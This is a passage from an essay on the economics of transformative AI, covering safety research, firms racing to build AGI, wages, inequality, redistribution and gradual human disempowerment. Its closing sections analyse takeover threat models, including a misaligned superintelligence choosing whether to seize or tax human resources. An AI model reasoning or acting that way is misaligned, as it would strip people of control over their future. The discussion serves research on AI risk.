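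Gan considers a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, which slows the development of more capable AI. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer.

These results depend on how much danger safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred the figure of 8.3% a month from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Jones likewise assumes how much risk a year's GDP spent on safety would remove, and models of competition between AI companies assume that safety work reduces danger. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a model deceive people less often, but turning that result into a change in the probability of extinction requires further assumptions. If better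 evidence allowed the government to be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, and not just 69% as productive, the five-year loss to customers could fall from 13% to about 4%.

### Why companies take too much risk

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people not involved in the decision, such as the pollution from a factory. The risk of an AI catastrophe is an externality because, although the owners and staff of the company that creates it might die, most of the harm would fall on billions of other people. Jones thinks that, without intervention, the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some change could make everyone better off. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

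Governments also have a weak incentive to pay for safety research, since a country with 4% of the world's population gets only about 4% of the benefit in lives saved. In a 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister Andrew Leigh argues that markets and governments are both likely to underinvest in preventing extinction, because protection benefits every country whether or not it pays, and much of the benefit goes to future generations.

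In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that ignore part of the harm from a new technology adopt it too quickly, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media companies might be among the first to adopt AI because AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for them, even though it could be disastrous for democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm it ignores would solve both problems, but the government would need detailed information to set the rates. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing the order. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses could change the order, and the government could lift it once the technology had proved reasonably safe.

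### Racing to be first

Competition gives companies a further reason to neglect safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

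The risk rises when the same total resources are spread across more firms. A single firm that moves faster only gets sooner a prize it would have won anyway, whereas one of ten firms can use speed to take the prize from the other nine, while everyone shares the extra danger. Each firm therefore devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

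Above a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. To see how this can happen, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and a 40% chance of success, worth 100 to the winner. The expected value of winning is

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20,

so a firm on its own would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −60. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it can expect

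−60 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = −40.

Joining the race is better for the firm, although both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. The example leaves out the extra danger that a second firm adds, which makes the outcome even worse.

This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. A company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. Its behaviour doesn't prove that it is sincere, since a company may also support regulation to keep out smaller competitors.

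In the model, limiting the number of firms or running a cautious public project can make the race safer. The public project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. Giving each firm more computing power or other resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. That could conflict with sharing AI's gains widely, since a few protected firms might charge monopoly prices.

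The argument for fewer firms also depends on how the race works. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that rivalry can even make firms too slow to release AI. The advantages of being first can lead firms to release it too early, but a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

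*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the value of coordination in the same AI Futures Project scenario. Three competing companies complete the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose the 18-month pace. The model then produces the 69-month figure, which depends on the same unmeasured productivity of safety research.

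The race for commercial leadership explains about 65% of the difference in risk between competition and coordination. The rest comes from the externality, because companies don't pay for all the harm they might cause. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the race explains 44%. Making companies pay for the harm would therefore leave much of the difference in place if being first remained so valuable.

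A company that commits to caution can help, but probably not by much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company's rivals should slow down too if its commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, so restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

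Legal liability might also slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest in AI and deploy it as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper argues that liability could still deter firms, even though no court could collect damages after extinction. The same kind of misalignment could cause either extinction or a smaller disaster, and a firm can't reliably tell in advance which. A firm that wants to avoid paying for the smaller disaster therefore has reason to prevent both. Liability would deter less if the smaller disaster could cost more than the firm's assets, because bankruptcy would limit what the firm had to pay.

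## Who gains when machines can do most work

Jones's growth model assumes that everyone's consumption rises at the same rate. With transformative AI it might not, because machines could do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Economists who study this look at wages, which largely determine workers' living standards, and at the labour share of income.

The average wage and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. Autor and Kausik (2026) point out in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If AI raises output per worker to $1 million while the labour share falls to 10%, the average wage rises to $100,000.

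### When machines replace workers and when they help them

An extra lorry is of little use without another driver, so a firm with plenty of lorries will bid up drivers' pay. A self-driving lorry, however, competes with drivers. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily machines replace people. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. If the elasticity is below 1, machines and workers are *complements*, and building more machines raises the labour share. If it is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and building more machines lowers the labour share. If it is infinite, a fixed number of machines can always take a worker's place.

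Suppose workers and machine owners each start with half of all income. The number of machines then grows a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as high | 3.9 times as high | 99% |
| 2 | 30 times as high | 5.5 times as high | 9% |
| Infinite | 50.5 times as high | Unchanged | 1% |

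With an elasticity of 2, machines still make people somewhat more productive, so wages keep rising, but the owners' income rises much faster. If the number of machines kept growing, the labour share would fall towards zero and wages would never stop growing.

Most estimates put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at or below 1. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) examine what happens if AI pushes it above 1. They find that labour's share of income falls to zero in nearly every model in which machines take over production, but that wages could rise or fall.

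Wages could fall because investment goes where it earns the most. If robots that work without people become much more productive, investors will build robots instead of the equipment that human workers use. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, and robots' efficiency grows by 10% a year. In one of the survey's models, wages then rise only if workers' productivity grows by more than 5% a year.

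Machines and people would also compete for land, energy and minerals. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If their share is 5% and technology improves only the machines, wages in the survey's model still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is above 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages in the model fall towards zero.

Autor and Kausik are more optimistic. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share raises wages by 2.4%, and that a falling share would raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. However, the answer depends on the unit in which they measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes wages by

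(labour share × ln k − 1)%,

where k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, wages rise by 2.2%. Record the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, and they fall by 2%. The estimates are therefore weak evidence, although it remains true that wages can rise while the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and expect wages to fall if the labour share drops because firms have gained market power.

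### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. As technology improves, machines take over harder tasks, which raises output but also crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Investment in more machines, by contrast, makes the remaining human work scarcer and more valuable.

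Workers keep their advantage as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task. With ten units of machinery per unit of labour, they keep it until machines do 10/11, or about 91%, of tasks. Wages can start to fall earlier. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, wages grow rapidly until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, so past pay rises would give workers almost no warning of the fall.

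| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise for ever, at about the past century's pace |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

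In the baseline AGI scenario in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), growth eventually reaches 18% a year. Korinek and Suh also consider what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which society might reserve for people. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after machines were able to do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing fraction of its output.

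The early rise in wages is more certain than their eventual level. Trammell and Korinek note that the same historical data fit assumptions that imply quite different wages after full automation. These scenarios also describe possibilities well beyond the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers 2026 to 2030, and in the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and barely changes unemployment.

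### Wages tied to the cost of computing power

Even if machines could do everything, computing power would still be scarce, so people's work would still be worth something. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) values that work by the cost of the computing power needed to replicate it. If a firm can replicate an accountant's work with $30,000 of computing power a year, it will pay an accountant at most $30,000 a year.

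Restrepo distinguishes *essential work*, such as producing energy and food, which growth can't continue without, from *supplementary work*, such as hospitality or the arts, which can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy expands. Machines eventually do all the essential work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they cost less than machines would, so the cost of computing power limits their wages too.

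In this economy, the labour share can't exceed humans' share of all computing power. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all of today's computers combined. If four billion workers each count for 10¹⁷, computers' total power would have to double about 25 times before the human share fell to 1%. At the recent pace for Nvidia's chips, one doubling every ten months, that would take about 21 years. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that such growth can last, noting that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018.

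Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages. If AI had pushed their wages below that level, the economy could produce more by moving them to the zone, which can't be true of an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

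Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no automation at all, so workers could gain by that comparison and still be worse off than they are today. The people in the zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for the land and minerals they need, a problem Restrepo acknowledges. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work was worth.

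The difference in starting points also explains why Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. If general productivity stays the same in that model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no machines. That wage satisfies Restrepo's guarantee, but it would still be a disaster for someone used to a modern wage.

### Whether inequality of capital would grow without limit

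The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists replied that this process corrects itself, because the return on capital falls and wages rise as capital accumulates. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated future. Once machines no longer need workers, owners can keep adding machines without driving down their returns much.

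Ownership is already very unequal. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, according to Trammell and Patel, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They suggest the income figure might settle at around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

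Inequality would keep growing if the rich went on earning higher returns. If two fortunes start equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%, the first is six times as large as the second after a century and 39 times as large after two. Small investors may lack access to the best investments, because many AI companies are private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

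Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, the share can reach 100% only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on capital must always cover the value machines lose as they age, plus the 3–5% that savers want for waiting. If machines earn 30% a year and lose 10% of their value, and savers want 4%, investors will build more. But if rapid progress makes machines obsolete so fast that they lose 30% a year, the same return is no longer enough, and investors will stop adding to the stock. The capital share might then level off at, say, 70%.

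Albrecht overstates the point by calling a labour share of zero a knife-edge case. Returns only have to stay above a threshold, which many combinations of assumptions would allow, though nobody has shown that they would stay above it. The dispute also matters less for inequality than it seems. If the richest tenth of people owned 90% of capital, a capital share of 70% would by itself give them 63% of all income.

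According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI becomes powerful enough to do everything but property law never changes. This is a strong objection to forecasts about who will own the galaxies in a thousand years, but a weaker one to forecasts about the first few decades. Thompson also points out that people found new kinds of work when they were no longer needed on farms. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this would happen again after full automation, because machines with every human ability could do the new jobs too.

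### Why it matters who gains

Suppose ninety workers earn 50 each and ten owners earn 300 each, for a total of 7,500. AI then raises total income by 20%, to 9,000, but each worker's income falls to 45 while each owner's rises to 495.

A total utilitarian would compare total wellbeing before and after. With log utility (γ = 1), it changes by

90 × ln(45/50) + 10 × ln(495/300) = −9.5 + 5.0 = −4.5.

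Total wellbeing falls although total income rises, and the same is true for any γ above about 0.7. Restoring the workers to 50 would take 450 of the owners' gain of 1,950, or 23%. The owners would still have 450 each, 50% more than before. Some economists approve of a change whenever the winners *could* compensate the losers in this way, but the workers remain worse off unless someone actually compensates them. A utilitarian would continue the transfers past 50, because an extra unit of income would still be worth nine times as much to a worker as to an owner, and would stop only when incomes were equal or further transfers would shrink total income too much.

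*Prioritarianism* gives extra weight to the wellbeing of worse-off people, even after accounting for how much more an extra dollar benefits them. On this view, the workers' loss can be wrong even if γ is so low that total wellbeing rises. The philosopher John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible.

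Others care about *desert*, the idea that people should get what their effort or contribution has earned. This supports high rewards for someone who built a useful AI system, but not for someone who inherited shares in it. It may also support rewarding the millions of people whose writing and pictures AI companies used to train their models. In a fully automated economy, hardly any income would reflect anyone's effort.

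People who value *equal standing* object to relationships in which some people depend on others or must defer to them. Suppose AI instead multiplied total income by ten, to 75,000, while the workers' share fell from 60% to 10%. Each worker would have 83 and each owner 6,750. The workers would be two-thirds richer than before AI, so utilitarians and prioritarians would count this as an improvement. Someone concerned with equal standing might not, because an owner's income would have risen from 6 times a worker's to 81 times. Owners might also gain political power over everyone else.

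The case against redistribution rests partly on rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly and receive through voluntary exchange, even if taking it from them would do more good. This argument protects the owners of AI companies only if they acquired their wealth justly, which critics of the companies' use of data would dispute.

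Redistribution can also slow growth. If capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest half of that, the economy grows by 10%. If the government takes a quarter of the return and spends it on consumption, growth falls to 7.5%, and after 20 years the economy is 37% smaller than it would have been. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would do more damage in an automated economy than it does today, because growth would depend on saving. But governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work.

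### A shared risk and unshared gains

If AI could kill everyone, its developers are imposing a risk on billions of people who may gain little. Drivers also put others at risk, but most of those people travel by road themselves, or at least depend on goods that do. Those shared benefits help justify the risk of driving, but this justification is much weaker for activities whose benefits go to a few.

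If AI also brings a 1% chance of extinction, the workers in the two-group example need about 53 each, and compensating them takes about 37% of the owners' gain instead of 23%. If the risk is above 4.6%, even the owners' entire gain isn't enough. These figures assume log utility and that a worker values a year of life at six years of consumption, the figure Jones uses for the average American.

A workable requirement is that the people AI puts at risk have a say in the decision, through their governments, and a real share of the gains. A stricter view is that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their consent, whatever the payment. That view is less workable because eight billion people will never agree unanimously. It would therefore amount to a ban, which would also harm anyone whose illness AI might have cured.

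People in poorer countries are the least likely to have either. Many of these countries have grown quickly by combining imported technology with plentiful labour. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this advantage, and each country's relative income would depend on how much capital it started with. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would stay at roughly a tenth of US income per person. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in the developing world, including about half of South Africa's. In Jones's growth model, poorer people should accept more risk than richer people only if growth reaches them.

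National taxes in rich countries would not by themselves help anyone abroad. In *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection of essays from Stanford, Anna Yelizarova proposes a "global dividend" that would share AI's gains across borders, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025). The dividend would need the consent of the governments whose citizens own the capital.

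### How taxes, public shares and basic income would work

Governments that rely on taxing wages could run short of money just as more people need help. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when wages make up 60% of that income, but only 3% when they make up 10%. In the same collection, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood therefore argue for preserving governments' ability to raise money to support displaced workers and keep public services running.

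| Remedy | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | Takes part of owners' wealth or returns each year | Slows investment, and owners can invest abroad |
| Tax on computing power | Taxes the machines that replace workers | Slows automation and output, and data centres can move |
| Tax on consumption | Taxes owners when they spend | Leaves ownership concentrated |
| Tax on inheritance | Divides fortunes between generations | Collects only when wealth changes hands |
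| Tax on natural resources | Taxes assets that nobody can move | The base is only about 5% of income |
| Public or universal shares | Pay everyone a dividend from capital | Someone has to provide the shares |
| Basic income | Pays everyone the same amount | Needs one of the other measures to fund it |

Different remedies can have the same immediate effect. In the two-group example, an 11.1% tax on all income would fund a basic income of 10 each, leaving every worker with 50 and every owner with 450. A public fund that owned 10.1% of the owners' assets and paid everyone an equal dividend would produce the same incomes.

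If the owners' income doubled, the fund's dividend would double too, whereas a basic income fixed at 10 would stay the same until the government raised it. Norway already invests its oil profits in a public fund, which Autor and Kausik cite as a way for citizens to benefit from income that needs little labour. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns. In *The Digitalist Papers*, Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels propose "universal basic capital", which would give each person an ownership stake. Shares bought at market prices would mainly protect workers if AI turned out more profitable than investors expect, because the price already includes the expected profits. To transfer more, a government would have to tax owners or take some of their shares.

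Whether capital taxes help or hurt workers may depend on when governments introduce them. While workers still depend on machines to be productive, a tax that discourages investment lowers their wages, as Albrecht points out. Once machines can replace workers entirely, that effect largely disappears, but by then it may be harder to stop owners moving their capital. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Holding twice as much there as in the other would then take around a decade at a 5% return, but no more than a year at 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need close international cooperation, and they doubt countries would keep to it.

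Taxing inheritances may do less to discourage saving, because people seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

### Work as a source of purpose

None of these remedies replaces what people get from a job besides money. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Digitalist Papers* that if AI displaces work, societies will also have to find other sources of meaning, purpose and trust. Restrepo similarly argues that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI they "would not be missed".

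Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that jobs also give people a routine, status, company, skills and bargaining power, and that societies should consider separately how to replace each. A club or volunteer group could provide company and routine, for example, but not the bargaining power of workers who can strike.

People can lose paid work without losing purpose. Many retired people live contentedly without a job, although most of them can look back on a working life. Thompson and colleagues suggest that as people get richer, they may care more about creative or interesting work for its own sake. Full automation would then take away something they increasingly wanted, unless they found other activities as satisfying. A basic income could give them time to look for these, and some might choose work that a machine could do better.

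## Whether losing economic power could itself be a catastrophe

If the economy no longer needed most people's work, they might still be fed and housed, but they would have little power to insist on it. The models of growth and extinction leave this danger out, but it counts as an existential risk if the loss of power is permanent, even if nobody dies.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the human labour on which they depend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast it with a sudden AI takeover. No system has to rebel, and nobody has to intend the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

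1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because firms and states can't function without human work. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army and police.
3. AI that can do this work removes the need for people. It also weakens their deliberate choices, since someone without wages has little to spend.
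4. Where firms or states already profit by acting against people's interests, AI helps them do so more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company made rich by AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and those laws make it richer.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and they can't undo the change. At the extreme, they may be unable to secure food and shelter.

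Competition could drive this process even if everyone disliked where it was going. Suppose a retailer lets AI set prices and choose suppliers because AI is faster than its managers. Rivals that keep their managers in charge lose customers and soon copy the retailer. Similarly, a government that insists on human judgement in its army may fear falling behind a foreign rival.

### When a few owners hold the power

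AI systems could also stay obedient while their owners gained power over everyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, explores this as a worst case. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and factory owners needed healthy, educated workers, so the powerful had some reason to look after the rest. AI and robots could end that dependence. A family that owns a car factory might convert it to make robots that grow the family's food and build its houses. The family would then sell nothing and pay no wages, leaving the government with few transactions to tax.

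Carvalho describes how ownership could become so concentrated. Governments want growth and fear China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then finance and protect them. The companies buy up suppliers and customers. They can also raise prices once customers have dismissed their staff and reorganised around AI. A company that supplied much of a country's mental work could threaten to withdraw it, and withdrawal would have the effect of a national strike.

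Cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken this kind of monopoly. Carvalho thinks such AI became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that others could download. But the deeper problem doesn't depend on monopoly, because ten thousand owners of cheap AI would have no more need for workers than ten owners would.

Carvalho's closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals and traditional work. Many communities could no longer sustain their old way of life and struggled to join the new economy. Carvalho fears that AI could cause a similar collapse in human abilities. If an AI system improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%, fewer students will learn to program, and the same system might then beat 95% of the next generation. The comparison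 is a warning about how long such damage can last, but it is weak evidence about automation because colonised peoples also suffered conquest and dispossession.

The essay proposes three remedies. One is for competition policy to address control over the economy as well as prices and market shares. Suppose someone pays $51 billion for 51% of a $100 billion company. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The buyer now controls companies with a combined value of $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. If the companies are in different industries, a regulator who looks only at market shares may see no problem.

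Carvalho also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many officials, because a narrow elite would find it harder to control them. The remaining proposal is that democracies other than the United States build their own AI systems, so that they don't depend on American companies for labour and defence. Both this and stronger competition policy could conflict with safety, because in models of the race to build AI, more competitors often make the race more dangerous.

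### Whether being needed is what protects people

History only partly supports the idea that people have power because others need their work. Enslaved people did indispensable work and had almost no power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously. They vote, and most have younger relatives who care what happens to them.

Labour seems to give people power when they can withhold it. Carvalho, drawing on work by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that nineteenth-century European elites shared wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes. This makes the argument that AI could gradually disempower people more precise, because it ties people's power to their ability to make trouble for those who ignore them. AI could also reduce that ability by helping governments control unrest. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments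 in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases helped to prevent more of it.

States that rely on oil or mineral income offer a partial test, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that such governments have less reason to look after their people, and that the same would be true of a state that relied on AI taxes. It therefore recommends introducing the taxes before governments lose the incentive to do so.

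The evidence from these states is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens free health care and many public jobs but little say in government, so people can have a good standard of living without political power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one.

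These cases suggest that resource income can help rulers ignore their citizens, but that strong institutions can prevent this if they are already in place. Full automation would be a harder test because the government would need hardly anyone, which has not yet happened in any country. An oil state still needs engineers, soldiers and civil servants, and its rulers have to worry about whether the soldiers will obey.

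People would probably resist before things reached that point. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leaving out feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI.

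This makes an unopposed loss of power unlikely, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios little. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious countries did not fall so far behind that others could dictate to them.

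### Votes, law and property

People might keep their power through institutions even after their labour lost its value. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a reasonable starting point, since a majority that had lost its wages would have a strong motive to vote for taxes on AI and enough votes to pass them.

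*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep voting but lose power. Politicians would concentrate on visible but minor issues and leave important, obscure ones to AI. Each time, people would lose some of the expertise needed to challenge the next decision. For example, a parliament might still have the right to reject a budget drafted by AI but no longer have anyone able to write an alternative.

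Property could also protect people. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), the economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from what they own, provided that they and the AI systems accept the same law. Many people own too little for that, and even a large shareholding protects its owner only if courts and police enforce it. If the owners of AI also controlled the machines that enforced the law, they could choose which rights to respect.

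Law can still hold when one side is stronger. Courts often rule against governments, and governments usually comply because officials, soldiers and voters expect them to and might act if they refused. AI would weaken this protection most by replacing the people who could refuse an unlawful order. A country could therefore lower the danger by keeping people in those posts, even if machines could do the work more cheaply.

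The hardest question is whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard, requiring that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Delegating work to AI doesn't meet that standard as long as people can change its objectives or take the work back. A long period of misrule doesn't meet it either. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, fell out with each other or lost their armies' support. AI could make all three less likely, but nobody has shown that it would make recovery impossible.

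### When a misaligned superintelligence would spare people

If AI systems gained power and had their own goals, people's treatment would depend partly on what the systems could gain from them. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that wants resources and cares nothing for human welfare. In his analysis, it does better by trading as long as governments can punish theft. If it is too strong to punish, it may still do better by taking only part of what people produce.

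Suppose it could seize everything people have made this year, worth 100, but would get only 10 in each later year because people would have little reason to produce more. Alternatively, it could take 40 every year and leave them enough to keep working. If it values income next year at δ times the same income now, the yearly tax is better when

δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

or when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough for this, because it would have no natural lifespan. Attempts to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could therefore backfire if it became powerful anyway.

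Rival superintelligences could also protect people, since anyone robbed by one could move to another's territory. Even a superintelligence with a single chance to steal might pay people in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they needed to survive. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient.

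The conclusion depends on people being the best users of the resources they occupy. Suppose the superintelligence could itself produce 50 a year with the land and energy people now use. Seizing those resources would then bring 100 at once and 50 in every later year, which beats a tax of 40 however patient the superintelligence is. Thompson replies that it might have better uses for its abilities and leave simple production to people. That would save its effort, but people would still be using land and energy. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superior AI, but makes an exception for this case. If energy can be turned into computing power, starving people to make more AI might be profitable.

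Thompson's result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it rules out only total confiscation. If a machine taxed people forever and they had no say in it, they would have lost the power to shape their future. That would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone had enough to eat. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and finds that a patient slave owner would provide food, health care and education to the extent that these kept people productive.

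Mohseni asks when trade would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. Suppose an AI with no concern for people could produce a fraction θ (theta) of its full output without them. It would give up at most 1 − θ of all resources in exchange for their help. If AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. When θ is 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 40%, so there is a deal that suits both sides. When θ is 0.8, it would give up at most 20%, and there isn't. (This assumes that a quarter of the resources is also enough to keep people able to work.)

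This condition doesn't depend on the AI's ability, so a very capable AI would still pay well for help it couldn't replace. A richer economy also makes a deal possible at higher levels of AI independence. If resources became a hundred times as productive and people could live and work on 1% of them, trade could protect people until the AI was 99% independent. Once the AI was fully independent (θ = 1), people would need some other leverage. In the example with a quarter of resources, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. Mohseni assumes that independence grows with capability and that people's threats become relatively smaller. But the protection from trade could last if people keep finding new tasks that AI can't do.

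A peaceful agreement could still make people worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and by then people might have lost land and energy to AI competitors. Barnett, whom Mohseni also cites, argues that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That is plausible if the AI has no use for the land people occupy, but its indifference to them would offer little protection if it wanted that land.

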